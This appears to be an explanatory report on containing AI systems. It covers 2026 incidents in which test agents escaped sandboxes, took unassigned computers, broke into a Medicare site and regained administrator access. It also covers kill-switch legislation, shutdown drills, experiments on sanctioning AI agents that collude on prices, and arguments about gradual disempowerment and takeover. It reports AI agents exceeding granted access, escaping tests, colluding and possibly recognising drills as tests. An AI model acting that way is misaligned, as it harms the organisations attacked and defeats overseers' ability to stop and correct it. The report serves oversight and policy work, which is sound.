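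A pause also does little unless something changes before the restart. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July with a repaired service, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Later restarts had stricter conditions. OpenAI now approves each type of work separately, with limits on its network access. Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity tests after adding the classifier and moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It has resumed most of its training but is keeping some environments closed until a person reviews them.

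Both companies traced part of the problem to training, where feedback had amplified misbehaviour. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for solving tasks by probing off-limits parts of the system, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

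Anthropic had tried to correct this in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. But human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff decided there was no need to stop the evaluation in June.

### Should the law require an off switch?

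The case for a legal duty rests largely on those delays. OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its evaluations and ten days to find and shut down every copy of the models involved. It started building company-wide tools for this only after the attack. A company has little commercial reason to build such tools before an emergency. A government could also order a stop when a company's staff are reluctant to lose their own work.

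Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed such a duty in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. A draft dated 13 July applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from running and shut it down altogether. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeyed. The maximum daily fine equals about 15 days' revenue for the smallest company covered, but three and a half hours' revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

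The draft might not have covered the incidents of 2026. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and all of the incidents began in tests. A court might decide that an attack on a real company is not part of a test, but the text does not settle this. The draft also applies only to systems that a company makes available to others, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. The draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days, which may explain both gaps.

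The reporting duty would have helped only in part. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If the Medicare break-in had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by late August, about two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the US government, and OpenAI would still have taken eight weeks to discover the break-in.

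Critics of shutdown powers raise three main difficulties:

- **Dependence:** TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a shutdown order could disrupt businesses that rely on the model. The draft tells the department to consider this risk and suggests switching to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version may share the fault that led to the shutdown, though.
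- **Authority:** Somebody has to decide when the danger justifies an order, often with little information. Under the draft, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. The department has five days to reply, so a mistaken order could stand for a week before the company got an answer.
- **Scattered copies:** A developer can stop a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Hugging Face's investigators relied on exactly such a model, and an attacker could do the same.

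The last objection is the hardest to answer. It limits a shutdown duty to systems that stay on computers that the developers or their partners control. The duty could still be useful, because the agents in these incidents ran on such computers.

The bill was introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. Congress. Congressman Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it this year. For now, American companies face mainly voluntary arrangements. According to Lieu's office, an executive order of 2 June asked them to join tests of their models' cyber capabilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

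Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not explicitly require them to build a stop button.

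### Practising the stop

A legal duty to have an off switch does little if the switch doesn't work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and can no longer access any systems. It recommends withholding access to systems until agents pass the drill, and running the drill on teams of agents too.

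The check on access matters because the accounts and other material an agent creates can remain after it stops. After the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. In a separate evaluation that day, agents based on a different model had regained high-level access using material left over from the earlier attack. A drill that only confirmed that the first agents had stopped would have missed this serious problem.

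A useful drill would record the time from the order to stop until the last action by any agent, including actions already queued. It should take place at an inconvenient time, such as a weekend. It should also include the person who has to give the order, because OpenAI's difficulty on 27 June was that nobody gave it.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a stop procedure works, however. A procedure that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 drills in a row. A company that drilled once a month would need two and a half years to run 30 drills, and would probably have replaced its agents several times by then. Companies could run automated drills on test copies far more often, with occasional full drills to check the people and the live systems.

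An agent may recognise a drill as a test, so the drill should also cover measures that work without the agent's cooperation, such as withdrawing its permissions and cutting its network connection.

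## Can rules and sanctions hold groups of AI agents in check?

Withdrawing an agent's permissions stops that agent, but some harms come from how agents interact. Two pricing agents may each learn that the other follows its price increases, so customers pay more even though the agents never exchanged a message. Reid and colleagues cite evidence of this from German petrol stations, which used simpler software than today's AI agents. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers.

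Someone who inspected these agents one at a time might well approve both. Some researchers therefore want to govern the setting where agents interact, much as a state regulates a market without knowing what each trader wants. In this feedback loop, the sensor is a record of the agents' dealings, and the actuators are fees, fines and exclusion from the market.

### General ability from limited agents

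Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, make the most ambitious case for this approach. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear in a group of more limited agents, whereas most safety research assumes it will arrive as a single system. They call such a group "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth hands out the work and writes the report. None of them could do the whole job alone. The economic reason to expect such groups is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will often combine cheaper specialists.

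Tests of single agents would miss this kind of ability, and there may be no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that interact unusually closely.

The hypothesis is still speculative. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for it, but only in one narrow field. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately connecting agents across their business. The argument also rests partly on the patchy skills of single agents in 2025. Those skills have improved quickly since, so a group may not get there before a single agent does.

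### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a sandbox economy, a set of digital markets separate from the ordinary economy and with its own rules.

| Rule | How it would work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Each agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner | An owner whom a court can reach |
| Audit record | Every transaction goes into a log that nobody can alter afterwards | Someone who reads the log in time |
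| Reputation and deposits | An agent puts down money before risky work and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence | The overseer's accuracy |
| Taxes | Agents pay for the burdens they put on others | A fair estimate of the burden |
| Tiered circuit breakers | Fees rise or rate limits tighten for one group of agents first, and a general pause follows if necessary | A threshold on the right quantity |

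One proposed tax is more precise than the flat transaction tax, which had little effect in the SWARM simulation. An agent adding information to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the information duplicated existing entries, and a low fee if it was new and verifiable. The fee would fall mainly on agents that make the database worse for others.

These market rules are one of four layers, alongside minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. The minimum standards require every agent to be individually aligned, so Tomašev and colleagues do not offer the market as a replacement for alignment. They say the layers will be robust enough together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, and the evidence on AI monitors gives some reason to doubt that they are.

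### What gets in and out

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a sandbox permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. They point out that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since its agents could not even book a hotel room. A completely permeable one is just the ordinary economy with AI agents in it. Whether a sandbox contains its agents' effects therefore depends on the controls on what passes between it and the outside economy.

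Suppose a sandbox has 10,000 agents that each make 1,000 deals a day, or 10 million deals. If one deal in 1,000 affects the outside world and a person checks each of these for two minutes, the checks take about 333 hours a day, which would require 42 full-time reviewers. If one deal in 100 has outside effects, the checks require over 400 reviewers. The operator would then probably automate the check or drop it, and most deals with outside effects would go through without a human decision.

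Trouble can also spread when a reviewer had no reason to stop any single deal. If most shops order their stock through the sandbox, a general pause will leave shelves empty. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A limit of $1 million a day on this exchange would stop a crash from draining more than that out of the sandbox each day, but it would not help a shop waiting for a delivery.

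No one person or company can set the permeability of such an economy. A platform with strict gates may lose customers to one with looser gates, so many companies must act together to tighten them. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without such coordination, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

### An experiment with sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside sanctions can stop AI agents from colluding in a simulated Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms can therefore all gain by producing less, or by not making the same products.

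Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and a second firm has the same costs the other way round. The price of each product is $100 minus $1 for every unit sold. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, both prices settle at about $63 and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, prices rise to $70 and each earns $900. Either firm could briefly earn more by entering the other's market, but the other would probably retaliate.

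In the experiment, two AI agents each ran a firm over many rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could not message each other, but they saw both firms' recent results and kept notes from round to round. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against each other, making six configurations. Each was run 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

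The first regime had no governance. Under the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production, and warned that someone might be monitoring, but there were no penalties. Under the third, a separate program compared the market data with fixed thresholds in every round. It checked for firms that changed output together, outputs that stayed unusually similar, and signs that each firm was taking over one product. A firm that kept crossing the thresholds first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could recover by behaving well for a few rounds. In each round, both firms received a notice of their status, any penalties and how to recover.

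Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms divided the market than they would under ordinary competition. In the example market above, a competing firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product, and severe collusion would begin at about 84%.

| Collusion tier | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
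|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 10 runs | 10 runs | 43 runs |
| 2 (moderate) | 16 runs | 18 runs | 25 runs |
| 3 (strong) | 19 runs | 22 runs | 17 runs |
| 4 (severe) | 45 runs | 40 runs | 5 runs |
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% with sanctions. The written prohibition gave no reliable improvement. With it, the mean collusion tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Sanctions lowered the mean in all six configurations. If sanctions had no effect, all six means would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

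The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It worked more as a feedback loop than as a deterrent, correcting collusion after it had begun. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the mechanism as deterrence, but agents that kept crossing the thresholds were not fully deterred.

### How far the result carries

The experiment is good evidence that sanctions can restrain agents whose instructions push them towards collusion. The fines may not account for the whole effect, though, because the notices also included repeated advice to spread output across both products, which the written prohibition lacked. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

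Another problem is that the program that punished the firms and the score used to judge the result both relied mainly on specialisation and concentration. In the worked market, the firms could still raise prices to $70 and earn about $791 each by keeping the normal 64% mix and producing less of everything, but the collusion tier would be 0. Total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than without governance, which is encouraging, but fines may account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

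The market was unusually easy to police in other ways:

- All the relevant actions were public, and deterrence depends on the chance of detection. Dividing the worked market gains each firm $178 a round. A fine of 35% of its $900 profit is $315, which outweighs that gain only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If firms could hide most of their sales and the chance fell to 10%, even a fine of 100% would not be enough.
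- There were only two firms, and therefore only one pair to watch. With 100 firms there are 4,950 pairs, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would produce about 50 false accusations. Larger groups find it harder to keep up a tacit arrangement, though, so there might be less collusion to detect.
- The agents had a goal that a fine could affect, because their instructions told them to maximise profit. Only the suspension would still work on an agent that is indifferent to profit, because it forces production to zero whatever the agent is trying to do.

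This last point limits what the experiment can show about systems with unknown goals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that their approach does not require looking inside the models, and the program never did. But the designers had supplied the goal themselves and chose the penalties to suit it.

The two proposals also differ on secrecy. In *Institutional AI* the rules are public, so that anyone can check how the program reached a decision. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers, because agents would otherwise stay just below them. A compromise may be possible, since the notices in the experiment named the kinds of behaviour being monitored but not the numerical thresholds. But when a threshold is secret, an owner whose agent is fined can't easily tell whether the fine was a mistake.

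### Agents that write their own rules

An outside authority may be too slow, or may not exist, so it would help if agents could govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested this with groups of five agents that shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. The agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The laws could limit catches, move resources between agents or expel a member.

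Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 groups (52.5%) lasted all 12 rounds without starvation when there were no laws, compared with 30 of 40 (75.0%) when there were. This difference could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. One group in 40 survived without starvation when agents could make laws, and none did when they couldn't. Expelling a member was a possible remedy, but the agents rarely agreed to it. Across all versions, 16.9% of proposed laws would visibly have expelled a named member, and only 1.6% of those passed.

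The way a law was presented strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm put one expulsion law from a game to voters in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they had not missed it. In a separate test, agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one about self-interest.

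Two changes helped under scarcity. When each group started with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Giving the models more time to reason also let 11 groups survive without starvation, but all 11 shrank to do so. Letting one agent make laws alone saved only six groups. The treasury result is the most useful for designers of such systems because it suggests that a reserve can spare a group the painful decision to shrink.

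A fishery with five members is a very small test, and the agents' interests largely coincided with the group's survival. In many cases, people need protection from what the group wants. If the two firms in the Cournot market had voted on their own rules, they might well have chosen to divide the market, since both would gain and their customers would have no vote. Agents that govern themselves can solve their coordination problems, but outsiders still need someone to represent them.

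### When the agents have different owners

In both experiments, one program could see everything and enforce its decisions on everyone. Real agents increasingly act for companies that cannot see into each other's systems. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order. When the buyer and seller are separate companies, the seller may already have set stock aside, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend confirming the terms just before a deal closes, with a cooling-off period afterwards, which is a form of mandatory delay.

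Finding out who caused a failure is also harder. Suppose an order passes through four companies' agents and goes wrong. If each company has a 90% chance of having a usable record of its part, investigators can reconstruct the whole chain only about 66% of the time, and less often if the companies identify agents differently. Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system and a shared log in which each company signs its own entries. A signature proves that the company stands by the entry, but the entry could still be false.

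An agent that colludes successfully makes money for its owner at customers' expense, so the owner has little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues say that the marketplace's agreement should oblige companies to monitor for it and share what they find.

Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are temporary, which makes agents even harder to deter. The *Distributional AGI Safety* proposal addresses this by linking every agent to a legal owner. The fine then falls on a company, which cares about money even if its agent does not. This is probably the most practical way to sanction an agent with unknown goals. But it works only if the owner can control the agent, so the owner still needs the same filters, limits and monitors that a single agent requires.

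It also requires someone who can refuse entry to agents without a verified owner, so it cannot work on the open internet. Whoever runs the identity register and the circuit breakers for a large agent economy has great power over it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over these controls and switch them off or use them against others. Dividing the controls among several independent bodies would reduce that risk, but a general pause would then have to wait until those bodies agreed on it.

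## Do society's own feedback loops still work when AI does more of the work?

Any body that ran an identity register or a circuit breaker for AI agents would itself need supervision from courts, legislatures and ultimately voters. All containment relies on such institutions to write the rules, pay for monitoring and order reluctant companies to stop. These institutions stay responsive to people through their own feedback loops.

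### Loops that need people

| Loop | How people correct a firm or a state | Why the correction has force |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and consumer demand | They stop buying what they dislike | Firms compete for money that people earn by working |
| Votes and taxes | They elect someone else | The state lives largely on taxes from their work |
| Strikes | They stop working | The employer can't easily replace them |
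| Refusal to carry out orders | Soldiers, police officers and clerks decline or delay | The state can't act without them |
| Courts and the press | They sue, testify and publish | Insiders see the documents, and judges can follow the case |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of human influence in such loops. Some is deliberate, as when people vote or boycott a company. The rest exists because firms and states can't function without human labour, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

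The loop of wages and consumer demand has four steps:

1. A firm needs workers and pays them.
2. The workers spend their wages on things they want.
3. Firms see what sells and decide to make more of it.
4. To make more, they hire more workers, who then have money to spend.

Human work matters to this loop because it gives people money and because firms can't expand without it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year and pays $60 of that in wages. If output triples and AI does all the additional work, wages stay at $60 but fall from 60% of income to 20%. Workers can buy as much as before, but firms now have more to gain from serving whoever receives the other $240. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities.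 If demand from AI companies triples the price of land and electricity, the same $60 buys only a third as much of them.

The need for workers also creates friction. A company that wants to sell something harmful has to find people to make it, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

Friction matters even more when a state gives orders. Suppose a government tells 200 police officers to break up a peaceful protest by force, and needs at least 150 of them to obey. Each officer understands the order and independently has a 30% chance of refusing. On average 140 obey, so the operation succeeds only about 7% of the time, and the government learns not to rely on such orders. If machines that always obey replace 40 of the officers, the government needs only 110 of the remaining 160, and the operation succeeds about two-thirds of the time. With 100 machines it practically always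 succeeds, although half the force is still human. Real officers influence one another, so the change would be less abrupt, but refusals could still stop being an effective check well before full automation.

Developers could train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but that would be alignment, and the public would depend on whoever chose which orders the machines refuse. Containment alone can make matters worse, because the better a government controls its machines, the less it needs its officers' consent.

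### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these loops could weaken until people permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people could lose control this way without any AI gaining it.

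In the economy, competition is the main pressure to hand work to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for its investments may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. When earlier machines automated narrow tasks, people moved to other work, but AI may eventually do that work too. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI more likely to take them.

Because ideas needed human hosts, a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could weaken this crude safeguard by keeping such a belief in circulation with far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models,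 and models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent the persona, so people can still correct such a pattern when they notice and dislike it.

States educate their people and grant them rights partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil and therefore depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are far from destitute but have little say over who governs them. The comparison is therefore better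 evidence that citizens would lose political influence than that they would lose income. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was already one before it found oil. It also still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and no country yet shows what happens when a state needs neither.

Using one feedback loop to compensate for another that is failing may only move the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could protect incomes, but it would not make the state need its citizens again. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry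 did for decades, and so win rules that let them automate faster.

### Votes, ownership and the power to change course

*How to Count AIs* replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that states can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. This reply is strong as long as those powers still have an effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take their authority back, so more automation alone does not amount to disempowerment. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. That could happen even if they kept their formal authority. For example, a minister may have the legal right to switch off the AI system that pays pensions, but that right is of little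 use if nobody knows how to pay them without the system.

Shares in AI companies would give people an income without work, but might not preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%, then after ten years the family is 63% richer but the economy is nearly 14 times as large, so the family's share of it has fallen by 88%. A public fund that owned part of every AI company would avoid this loss, at least while the law protected its property.

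### Slow adoption and resistance

So far, AI agents are common in software development but, as The Decoder reported, rare elsewhere, and Reid and colleagues found few companies connecting them across their business. People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to keep spreading slowly. That would give institutions more time to react, but it is weak evidence that society's feedback loops will hold, because those who expect them to weaken expect it to happen gradually. Many users of Claude Code already switch off its permission checks, which suggests that human checks can lapse quickly once agents are useful.

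Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out negative feedback. He expects organised resistance like that of the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

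This criticism is largely fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and expect AI-equipped security forces to make it less effective. Resistance may also fail or meet opposition. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies may organise to defend those companies. Timing probably matters a great deal, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Workers who secure legal rights early therefore have better prospects than those who wait until AI can replace them. National differences help only if cautious countries can sustain their caution. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least influence.

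### How to tell whether a loop is weakening

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also track how much popular content people still create, and use the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it.

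Most of these figures measure how much AI does, which is only indirect evidence of whether a feedback loop still works. A more direct test is how strongly and how quickly an institution responds when people press for change. Suppose a ten-point shift in public opinion used to change spending on a policy by 4% within two years, and now changes it by 1% within five. The loop has weakened, even if elections take place on time and turnout is high.

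| Loop | Push | Response to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and consumer demand | Customers stop buying a product | How far and how soon firms cut production |
| Votes and taxes | Public opinion shifts | Change in laws and spending, and the delay |
| Strikes | Workers walk out | Output lost per day |
| Refusal to carry out orders | Officials object to an order | Share of such orders that the government changes or drops |
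| Courts and the press | A court rules against an agency | Time until the agency complies |

The most informative cases are those where people want something that powerful companies or officials oppose, because a government that already agrees with its voters will look responsive whether or not the feedback loop works. Institutions could also test whether they can take back a job they have delegated to AI. For example, a tax office might process one week's returns each year without AI and record how many it finishes.

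### Would selection defeat any controller?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the much stronger claim that an AI able to maintain and reproduce its own hardware would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its original goals and whatever controls surrounded it. They call this substrate needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. As in gradual disempowerment, the danger comes from a missing dependence. Machines would not die without air and water, so they lack the reason people have to protect them.

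*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps:

1. No system can fully sense, model and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its parts will therefore favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
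5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, parts that are best at meeting their own needs replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines will therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life.

This kind of selection doesn't require intention. Any part whose side effects happen to help it last or spread becomes more common, like a cancer cell that the immune system has missed. Selection acts on all of a part's effects, but a controller can correct only those it can sense or predict. If the argument is right, alignment fails along with containment, because even an AI whose goal was to protect people would lose control of its own parts.

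Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends on step 5. The summary gives reasons to find this step plausible but treats the proof as beyond its scope. When a reader asked for the proof in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a defender replied that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument. The reply may be sincere, but it does not prove the central inequality.

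Another commenter objected that small errors need not build up until the whole system fails. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a more intelligent system could put more resources into backups. Suppose ten growth-seeking parts appear every month, their number doubles monthly if left alone, and the controller removes 60% of them each month. Their number levels off at 50. If the controller removes only 40%, there are about 450,000 after 50 months. The controller can therefore miss many of these parts and still limit their number, as long as it removes more than half each month.

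In this example, step 5 amounts to claiming that every controller must eventually fall below that threshold. It might, because selection also favours parts that the controller fails to detect. But this depends on how often such parts appear and how fast the controller improves, and the nine steps include neither rate. So they also don't show whether the process would take a century or a billion years, although the summary's author says the argument assumes neither infinite time nor a timescale too long to matter.

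*Lenses of Control*, a follow-up to the summary, answers that low failure rates concern the wrong kind of error. Aircraft engineers have been good at preventing crashes but have done much less about the wider effects of jet travel on society. The plough produced more food but also helped bring about dense populations, powerful elites and large-scale war. A very capable AI would change the world on a similar scale and then have to operate in the world it had changed.

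This is a good reason to expect surprises, but a controller such as a thermostat doesn't have to foresee every disturbance. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive could measure the air, the water and the temperature, and shut down whatever was damaging them. It would fail if the damage was irreversible, grew faster than the AI could correct it, or affected something it didn't measure. Those are serious possibilities, but they depend on the system and don't show that every controller must fail.

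*Lenses of Control* concludes that the only safe course is never to build artificial general intelligence. That would follow if someone proved step 5. Even without a proof, the argument is a reason for caution about machinery that can reproduce without people. Its premises apply only once such machinery can sustain itself, so people could block the process by keeping chip factories and power stations dependent on human workers. Those workers could stop the machinery by going on strike, though competition would give companies a reason to replace them.

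## Can containment replace alignment?

Keeping chip factories dependent on human workers is also a form of containment, because it would limit what an AI could do but leave its goals unchanged. Some writers think advanced AI can be kept safe mainly through outside limits like this. Others think such limits work only when combined with alignment, or that they will fail once a system is far more capable than the people overseeing it.

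### Control without solving alignment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for relying mainly on outside controls. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. On their account, people could lose control in two steps. A more capable system gains power, then uses it against people's interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the system. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can stop a capable system from becoming powerful.

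Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on alignment, partly because a model often has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive e-mail, for example, could be for a marketing campaign or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving away their passwords. Accepting such requests helps criminals, but refusing them makes the model useless to honest marketers. Giving the model much more information about its users would make it better at separating the two, but thieves could then steal that information. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences outside the model, in e-mail filters, browsers and staff training, which work regardless of who wrote the message. They expect the same kind of defence to protect against AI systems with bad goals of their own.

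This is a strong argument about criminals who misuse a model. It is weaker for misaligned agents, because an e-mail filter that keeps out strangers doesn't stop an agent to which the company has given a password. For such agents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on external controls, such as audits, limited permissions, circuit breakers, reversible actions, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They reject human approval of every action, because the reviewer either approves actions without properly checking them or makes the company too slow to compete. Much of this agrees with Lee's view that people already know how to supervise other people.

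### How does capability turn into power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case requires capability to turn into power slowly, or only with people's consent. They expect people who use AI to keep up with AI working alone, except in a few tasks that require superhuman speed. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, narrow automated tools handle those tasks while people remain in charge of the reactor. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

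The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this view, because the agents took access that nobody had trusted them with. Those that attacked Hugging Face took control of computers that nobody had assigned to them, and the agent that broke into the Medicare site had been given an ordinary research task. Even if both predictions are right, an AI can still be better than most people at breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that the companies redesigned their systems afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes cutting the whole training cluster off from the internet. That is a fair reply, but OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare break-in, and an agent with worse goals could have done a lot of damage in that time.

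People may also hand power to AI voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a foreseeable future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Suppose an executive and an AI adviser disagree about 20 decisions in a year, and the adviser is right about 15 of them. An executive who always defers makes ten more correct decisions than one who never does, so competition favours executives who defer. They keep their titles, but the AI determines what their companies do. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to take humans out of the loop as soon as those humans stop contributing to it.

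Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will constantly be tempted to remove people, but they expect the resulting errors to discourage this. That may work for errors that appear quickly and cost the company money. It would not help with an AI adviser that gives excellent advice for years and then ruinous advice.

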